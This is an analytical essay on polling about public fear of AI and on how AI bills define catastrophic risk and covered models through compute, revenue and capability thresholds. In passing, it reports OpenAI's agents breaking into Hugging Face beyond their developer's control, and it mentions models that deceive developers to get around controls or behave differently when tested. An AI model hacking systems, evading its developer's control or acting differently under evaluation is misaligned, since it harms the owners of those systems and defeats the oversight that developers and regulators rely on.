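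Critics of the 2023 letters made a different complaint. In an editorial excerpted by the AI Now Institute, which researches the social consequences of AI, the journal *Nature* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, drives countries to compete and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Amba Kak, the institute's director, said that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The attendance list at Bletchley Park partly supports her point. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, as did executives from Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Kak also attended, so critics were not entirely excluded, but she was one critic among many executives.

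The editorial's prediction that frightening talk would protect the industry from regulation has fared worse. In September 2026, at least one senator quoted the companies' warnings in support of a ban that the companies had not requested. Berkowitz suggests that the chief executives may have endorsed pacing because it was their only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. That motive would be self-interested, but it would also mean that by then the companies were responding to public alarm as well as causing it.

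## Finding out what the public fears and what it wants done

Pollsters measure public concern about AI by asking a representative sample of people the same questions. In the United States, they nearly always find that most people are worried about AI and want stricter rules for it. Someone drafting a rule can easily read too much into these results, because people may worry about AI without expecting a catastrophe, or endorse a rule after a few seconds' thought and never let it influence their vote. Pollsters need different questions to tell these attitudes apart, and the answers can differ by tens of percentage points.

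### Who asked what

Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) provides a useful early baseline. For this study, YouGov asked 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release, whether they agreed that AI and robots require careful management. Eighty-two percent agreed and 6 percent disagreed. But the statement mentions no drawback, regulator or restriction, so an enthusiast could accept it as readily as someone who wanted a ban. More specific questions divided people. Thirty-one percent supported developing machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, while 27 percent opposed it. Twelve percent expected such machines to be extremely bad for humanity, possibly causing extinction.

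Organizations that campaign for regulation have since produced some of the most quoted polls. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) came out in the same month as the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute, in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), calls its research independent, but it also advocates government oversight of AI. Universities and news organizations run polls too, including *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), from the political magazine The Argument. A sponsor's interest can influence which questions the pollster asks and how it sums up the answers, though it does not make people's answers false.

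| Survey | Dates and sample (all US) | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | June 6–14, 2018; 2,000 adults | Whether AI and robots require careful management | 82% agree, 6% disagree |
| Future of Life Institute | September 29–October 5, 2025; 2,000 adults | How superhuman AI should develop, after reading definitions | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
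| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 2026; 1,330 adult citizens | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction; which two issues matter most | 27% likely; 6% name AI among their top two issues |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Whether they prefer mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |

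Annenberg's question is the most balanced of these because people could also answer that the government had done too much. Annenberg surveyed a nationally representative sample, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The AI Policy Institute recruited from online panels that people volunteer to join. It weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, but weighting cannot fully correct for whatever makes some people volunteer for surveys, and the institute's stated margin of error does not account for this.

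The Future of Life Institute's 64 percent figure combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never allow superhuman AI, although the two groups would want different laws. Respondents had also just read definitions of technologies that many of them had probably never considered. Their answers are useful evidence of how people react to a short briefing, but the institute went further and called the public's preference a "clear mandate" for policymakers.

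### A 19-point shift from one changed alternative

The poll by the AI Policy Institute shows how the alternative offered can change a result. When voters chose between banning data centers in their area and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, the ban won by 57 percent to 21. In another question, the alternative was to allow a data center whose AI systems would have to meet safety and other requirements. Support for the identically worded ban fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent chose to allow the data center.

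Chance cannot explain a shift of that size. The poll's sampling margin is 4.2 points, which means that the 57 percent could plausibly stand for anything from about 53 to 61 percent of likely voters. A difference between two results has a wider margin, because chance affects both of them. If two separate samples of this size had answered the two questions, the margin on the difference would be

√(4.2² + 4.2²) ≈ 5.9 points

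If the institute had instead put each version to half of its sample, the margin of error would be about 8.4 points. The 19-point shift is more than twice that, and four and a half times the margin the institute printed. The printed margin covers only chance in who was sampled, not the effect of question wording.

The rules for the regulated data center covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and worker protections such as retraining. The poll cannot show which of these won people over, so a legislator who offered only one of them might not get 47 percent support.

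Support for a ban on AI more powerful than today's varied even more with the alternative offered. The ban won by 63 percent to 17 against no regulation, but lost by 66 percent to 21 against mandatory standards. It would have lasted until research proved such systems safe, so it resembles what most people accepted in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Supporters of prohibition can truthfully quote the 63 percent and opponents the 21, but the figure from the choice legislators will face is more useful to a drafter. That may well be the 63 percent if nobody has put a workable set of standards before them.

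### Statements that are easy to agree with

Support is usually highest for statements that people can accept without giving anything up. In the same poll, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The question left out what a switch would cost and how it would work, and the institute lists very different possibilities, from controls on specialized computer chips to cutting off a data center's electricity. Eighty-four percent also agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. That statement combines two claims, so a person who considers the risk small but would like Congress to look into it cannot answer accurately.

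The institute's tougher questions paired each policy with its strongest objection. Across eight versions of a question about federal oversight, including some that named only one proposal, support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, which still won by 59 percent to 23 percent. The polls therefore support the claim that most voters want some federal oversight, but the percentage in a press release depends heavily on the question asked.

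The gap between the parties also depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute found that 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans preferred standards to no regulation, and called partisan differences negligible. But in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 77 percent of Democrats and only 53 percent of Republicans agreed that the government had done too little. Annenberg's respondents were judging a government led by President Trump, while the AI Policy Institute's were judging a policy, with no politician named. The small gap on standards may widen once party leaders take sides on a particular bill. For now, many people have no party to follow on AI policy. In July 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on the issue.

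Differences between polls can also be hard to explain. In April 2023, weeks after the pause letter, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, estimated from a poll of 2,444 adults that 51 percent of Americans would support a pause on some AI research and 25 percent would oppose it. YouGov had found support of 58 to 61 percent. Rethink Priorities had told respondents that some technology leaders disagreed with the letter, and it suggested that this more neutral wording might explain its lower figure. But one version of YouGov's question also included a statement of opposition, and 60 percent still supported a pause, so the difference may come from the samples.

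Offering a neutral option in a poll can make opposition look smaller. Annenberg found 49 percent opposed to new data centers in their area, 21 percent in favor and 30 percent neutral. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included a similar question. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 72 percent of the 1,202 adults polled were opposed and 21 percent were in favor. Support was the same in both polls. Opposition may have grown in the half year between them, but much of the difference could be people who would have chosen a neutral answer if Quinnipiac had offered one.

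### How many people expect extinction

Surveys have put the share of Americans who fear that AI could end humanity at anything from 4 to 73 percent. The lowest figure comes from a 2023 Rethink Priorities poll that asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. Four percent picked AI and 42 percent picked nuclear war. In the same poll, 9 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22 percent thought so within 50 years. In 2026, The Argument found that 27 percent considered extinction from AI likely. The highest figure is from the Quinnipiac University Poll, in which 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

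The earliest and latest of these results are three years apart, so opinion may have changed, but the questions also measure different things. People can be very concerned about a terrible outcome even if they think it's improbable, so far more of them will express concern about it than will call it likely. The 73 percent measures concern, so a drafter can't use it to estimate how many people expect a catastrophe.

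Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to do harm or autonomous AI agents doing harm. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose agents, so a proposal aimed only at loss of control would leave out the threat that more people chose.

Trends are reliable only when the same pollster repeats the same question, as Quinnipiac did when it asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from a year earlier. In late September the figure was 53 percent. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, so those events do not seem to have made people more pessimistic about AI in their own lives. They may still have changed views on extinction, which this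 question does not measure.

Two other polls from that autumn measured how many people thought AI was moving too fast. In mid-September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters thought so. Three weeks later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported 64 percent of all adults, from a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. The 14-point difference is not evidence of a trend, because different organizations ran the polls and surveyed different populations.

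### What people care about when nobody asks

Salience is how much an issue weighs with people when they are not prompted to think of it. On AI, it is much lower than agreement. In a poll by The Argument, 27 percent of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Twenty-five percent of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. Most of the 6 percent who named AI therefore did not think extinction was likely, and presumably had something else in mind, such as jobs or data centers.

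When people are asked to name their top issue, few name any one issue, with almost no exceptions, so the 6 percent is a little less striking. Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. In May 2026, only 15 percent named inflation or the high cost of living, but that doesn't mean the other 85 percent didn't care about prices.

AP-NORC surveyed 1,119 adults on October 8–12, 2026, a few weeks before the congressional elections. According to EconoTimes, 35 percent named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 84 percent for the cost of living, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the war with Iran. The margin of error was 3.9 points. The 35 percent is not comparable with the 6 percent in The Argument's earlier poll, because people could choose only two issues in that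 poll and many in this one. But it is far below the 64 percent who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

Other pollsters found a similar order. Pew found that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The economy, health care and the war led Gallup's list (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Gallup also found that 30 percent called the construction of data centers extremely important to their vote. That is a large share for such a new issue, but some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or land, and some may want more data centers.

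News coverage often treats people's agreement with a position as a sign that the issue matters to them. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) reported on a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters also wanted the government to write new AI regulations. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters in a study by the firm Bryson Gillette opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but opposition alone could not show that the issue would affect anyone's vote. Congressional staff seem to distinguish between what voters support and what matters most to them. In an April 2026 survey reported in *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026), only 6 percent of senior staffers expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, while 93 percent expected the cost of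 living to be.

People may give AI a low priority because they expect it to hurt somebody else. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that about 40 percent of Americans considered generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23 percent considered it that risky for themselves. The low priority could change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the national right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how strongly people would react once it happened. The comparison is a guess, and Jain says that anyone who claims to know the politics of AI is lying.

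### Whom people would trust to oversee AI

Support for oversight is also broader than support for any particular overseer. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 through a representative panel run by the research organization RAND. When asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78 percent rated it 6 or more out of 10, and 48 percent rated it 10. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above".

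Among people who did choose an institution, more than half preferred either a partnership of several countries or one between government and business. Those who rated monitoring as more important were more likely to choose the multinational partnership, which is surprising because most of the sample also thought it important for the United States to lead the world in AI. However, the question was about managing and operating AI systems, not inspecting the companies that operate them, so the survey is weak support for any particular regulator. Someone might want an international body to inspect the systems and an American company to run them, or the other way around.

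People are clearer about whom they distrust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) still found that technology companies ranked fourth among the bodies people thought should decide how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16 percent of US voters would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states act until Congress passes a law.

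### Polls outside the United States

Most Europeans, like most Americans, want AI to be carefully managed. Zhang and Dafoe took their question from a 2017 survey of the European Union, where 88 percent agreed, six points more than in the United States. They attribute part of the difference to the larger share of Americans who said they did not know.

People outside the United States also give AI low priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public over AI risks, ran the survey in June 2025. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Sixty percent worried about AI's effect on human relationships, and 57 percent worried about its effect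 on jobs. Only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

Those five countries are all wealthy or fairly wealthy, and opinion varies more across a wider group. In 2025, Pew researchers asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, but only 16 percent of South Koreans were. The median across the 25 countries was 34 percent. A government negotiating an international agreement therefore cannot assume that its partners face the same public pressure. The survey also measured only general feelings about AI, not support for any specific rule.

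### What researchers expect, and what a median hides

Campaigners and critics both quote surveys of AI researchers. The largest, run by the research group AI Impacts in late 2023, received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A 2016 survey had also found a 5 percent median for outcomes as bad as extinction, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call that figure a frequently cited fact.

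A median doesn't show how much the answers varied. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Researchers also don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

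The answers were also inconsistent. AI Impacts asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, and others about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The second case is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but the median estimate was 10 percent for the second and 5 percent for the first. Forecasts of progress had the same problem. The researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116. The answers show that many qualified people take the risk seriously, but they are weak evidence of its exact size.

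Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. In a later survey of 111 AI experts, published by Severin Field in 2025, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea at the center of the best-known argument for those risks. So some experts who reject the argument, and some who accept its conclusion, may never have examined it. Both surveys predate the incidents and insider warnings of 2026, so neither is a good guide to what researchers believe now.

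### Which messages persuade people to act

Campaigners who want voters to care more about AI have tested what to tell them. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages with 1,063 Americans, covering six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Fifteen times, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method stops people from giving every message a high score. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

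Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The experiment did not test these explanations. It also used only three messages per theme, so one bad message could distort a theme's result. The mental health theme's average was neutral without a poorly rated message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Better-written messages about extinction might also have done better.

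The method also gives only relative scores, so the last-place finish for warnings of extinction shows that people found other messages more compelling, not that the warnings had no effect. And because people only judged the messages, a winning message could still fail to get anyone to sign a petition or call their representatives. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected their own job to political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

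An earlier experiment gives some support to the doubts about extinction messages. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe told some respondents about AI's threat to humanity before asking whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. The message did not change views on either policy, but information about the risks of an arms race slightly reduced support for the military investment. People apparently responded more to a danger obviously connected to the policy.

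### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics think that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Nature* took this position in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

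Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, break the objection into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly brings more hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. These effects leave less room for dealing with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the growth. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present problems.

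Hoes and Gilardi tested whether hearing about existential risks from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some read five headlines about existential risks, others five about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

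Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they rated as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read. The second experiment came closest to showing that existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In it, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of comparisons, and it did not appear in the third, larger experiment.

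This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But the experiments did not test the critics' stronger claim, which is about institutions. A participant can rate every harm highly, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. A single set of headlines also cannot reproduce years of coverage. To test the claim about institutions, researchers would have to compare how hearings, bills and grants changed as talk of extinction grew, and separate that from the effects of AI's progress. Until someone does, critics can reasonably suspect that such a distraction exists, but it has not been established.

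Trippenbach and colleagues would use concern about jobs and children to build demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. This may be a good way to get voters' attention, but people who support a bill because they fear for their jobs have not endorsed limits on training frontier models, and they may feel cheated if the bill does nothing for workers. A bill that relies on their support needs provisions that address their worries.

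## Defining the danger and the systems a rule covers

A court or agency can enforce a rule only if it can tell which companies the rule applies to and what they must avoid. Statements of concern rarely specify either. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, opens with a "sense of Congress" that advancing AI poses significant risks to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and labor markets. That passage only records an opinion, so nobody could violate it. The bill would also have the Secretary of Energy set up a program to evaluate advanced AI, and the officials running it would need to know which systems count as advanced and which dangers to look for.

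A law can be somewhat vague about the danger if it identifies exactly which companies it covers, because those companies at least know to ask the regulator what the law means. If it is vague about both, a company could break the law without realizing that it applied.

### Three definitions of the harm

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has the definition a court could most easily apply. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack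 or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

These numbers are far below extinction, so a regulator worried about an incident that could kill billions of people doesn't have to persuade a judge that extinction is possible. But the law sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so a company and a regulator could agree that a model might kill thousands of people and still disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance of that is material.

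The words "single incident" also leave out most passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions over to AI one at a time. Because the $1 billion refers to property, it is unclear whether business lost during a long internet outage would count.

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without such numbers, as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale, from the model's maker to the businesses and people who use products built on it. Regulators could apply this definition to gradual harm or to a danger nobody has thought of yet, but it doesn't specify what a company should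 test for.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, names four specific systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Under the code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model, even if no one has been hurt.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence defines a forbidden kind of system instead of a forbidden harm. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarized their definition before they released the bill. It covered AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covered AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including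 by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Because the definition uses the word "match", a prosecutor could argue that current models meet its first part, since they already match most people on a wide range of written tasks. The bill itself may be narrower. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both describe a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Even "exceeds" leaves open whether the comparison is with an average person or with the best expert in each field. The second part is hard to prove because no one could safely test whether a system can disempower humanity. An agency would have to infer this from lesser abilities, and experts would disagree about the inference.

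The definition also differs from the bill's stated purpose. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the sponsors want to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control". But both parts of the definition are about what a system can do, so a superhuman system would remain illegal even if researchers proved that people could control it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would have lifted its prohibition in that case, given strong public support. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was a likely ally of the bill, since he told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he could accept a pause lasting years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the proposal because its ban would be permanent and unilateral.

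The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably be treated differently under each text. It injured nobody and did far less damage than SB 53 describes, although it may be evidence that a catastrophic risk exists. SB 53's list of "critical safety incidents" includes loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in might still qualify under another entry, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. It fits the European code's description of loss of control better, since OpenAI was not reliably directing its agents. The Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw the model itself, because the ability to hack into computers is one of the traits it prohibits.

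### Counting training compute

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so legislators often decide which models to cover by how much computation is used to train them. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. The EU presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and has no such exceptions.

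Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute with a simple formula, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes during training. To process one token, a computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N is the number used per token.

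For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the result is

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Such a model is well above the EU's compute threshold but has used only about a third of the compute needed to reach California's threshold. Its developer could therefore be subject to the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models but not to SB 53.

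The formula covers only pretraining. Developers now also use a great deal of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. SB 53 counts this and any later fine-tuning toward its threshold, and the AI Act's preamble also counts the generation of artificial training data. The table shows how further training changes the status of the example model. It also includes a real model, V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

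| Model and training | Compute (FLOP) | EU line, 10^25 | California line, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Example model, pretraining | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Example model, with as much compute again on later training | 7.2 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Example model, with twice as much again on later training | 1.08 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

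DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many tests. Its training compute was a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. This shows that a model can be near the frontier and still fall below both thresholds, though it doesn't prove that V3 was dangerous.

Developers can also improve a model's answers without further training by letting it reason for longer. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the example model uses 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An answer of a thousand tokens takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP, and one that follows a million tokens of reasoning takes a thousand times as much. Neither adds to the training total unless the developer then trains a model on the results. A company could also run thousands of copies of a model together as agents. The group might do things that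 a single copy could not, but a training threshold would apply to both in the same way.

Small models trained on the answers of larger ones create another gap. The European count includes the compute used to generate those answers, but neither text clearly includes the compute used to train the larger model. A company could therefore transfer some of a high-compute model's abilities to a model with a low compute count.

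### How a compute threshold ages

As researchers find better training methods, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, while the number in the law stays the same. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a tenfold gap closes in

ln(10) / ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years

If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, a developer could produce the same ability with 10^25 FLOP about two years later. SB 53 would not cover the new model.

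The threefold rate is close to an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Using data on models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. A tenfold gap would close in about 1.4 years at the fast end of that range and 3.9 years at the slow end. They measured performance by how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to whether it can help build a weapon or hack into a computer.

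Progress may be faster now. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November 2026 report in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they previously would have in two. Benchmark scores also rise when a company uses more compute, so this is not a direct estimate of efficiency. But if efficiency gains had doubled in speed too, the compute requirement would fall ninefold a year, and a tenfold gap would close in just over a year. A drafter should probably plan for one to two years instead of relying on the older average.

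Thresholds can also become too broad. Leading developers have kept using more compute, so models that are no longer near the frontier now exceed thresholds that only a few models once reached. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If a law is meant to cover the most capable models at any given time, the threshold has to rise as those models use more compute. If it is meant to stop a particular ability from spreading, such as help with a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as developers need less compute to produce that ability. A falling threshold would eventually cover universities and small companies, which may be unacceptable for other reasons.

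Both laws provide for updates. The European Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, beginning by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. If a tenfold gap closes in two years, missing even one legislative session could leave the definitions out of date.

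Researchers disagree about whether this makes compute a poor basis for regulation. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is an imperfect measure, but recommend it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. These positions are closer than they first appear, because Hooker's criticism is strongest when a threshold alone decides what a company may do. If exceeding the threshold only requires a developer to test its model, wrongly including a safe model takes some extra money and time. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, because the filter would never flag it.

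### Revenue, spending and tested abilities

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model above the compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The revenue threshold spares companies that could not afford the paperwork, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a company's research is. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A company with no revenue would have only the law's lighter duties even if it trained the most capable model in the world.

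A newer Californian bill, which a state senator introduced on December 8, 2026, uses spending instead. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and that have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. The bill would cover a well-funded company with nothing to sell. A company that found a cheaper way to train would probably stay covered, because it would still be paying for researchers and experiments. But the bill would not cover a group that spent a few million dollars making an existing open model more dangerous. The spending test therefore suits a rule about who is advancing the frontier better than a rule about misuse.

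Legislators could also assess a model's capabilities directly instead of relying on these substitutes. The EU does this in part, since compute only creates a presumption and the underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. That standard rises automatically as models improve, but because it is relative, a model could fall below it without becoming any safer.

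Capability tests have practical problems as well. Developers can test a model only after building it, so the results come too late for a rule about whether to build it. If a test doesn't find an ability, the testers may simply not have asked in the right way or given the model the right tools. Models also increasingly recognize tests and behave differently in them. And a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to look hard for abilities that trigger it. Compute is a cruder measure, but a model's behavior during testing doesn't affect it. A sensible law might therefore use compute or spending to decide who has to test, and the test results to decide what happens next.

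### Traits that might lead to superintelligence

The Sanders-Casar bill would also ban systems that are not yet superintelligent if they have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen explains that the bill lists six of these traits and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them, even inside their own company. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. The list also includes the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call.

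Schlangen objects that this would outlaw the AI that frontier developers already have. His best evidence is a September press release in which the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, those models have at least two of the forbidden traits.

The objection is a persuasive reading of the bill, and some of the other traits are even broader. Any chatbot that can play a character in a game can deceive a person, and many agents can edit the files that contain their own instructions. A court might read these traits more narrowly because of the bill's purpose, but a company would have to risk prosecution to find out.

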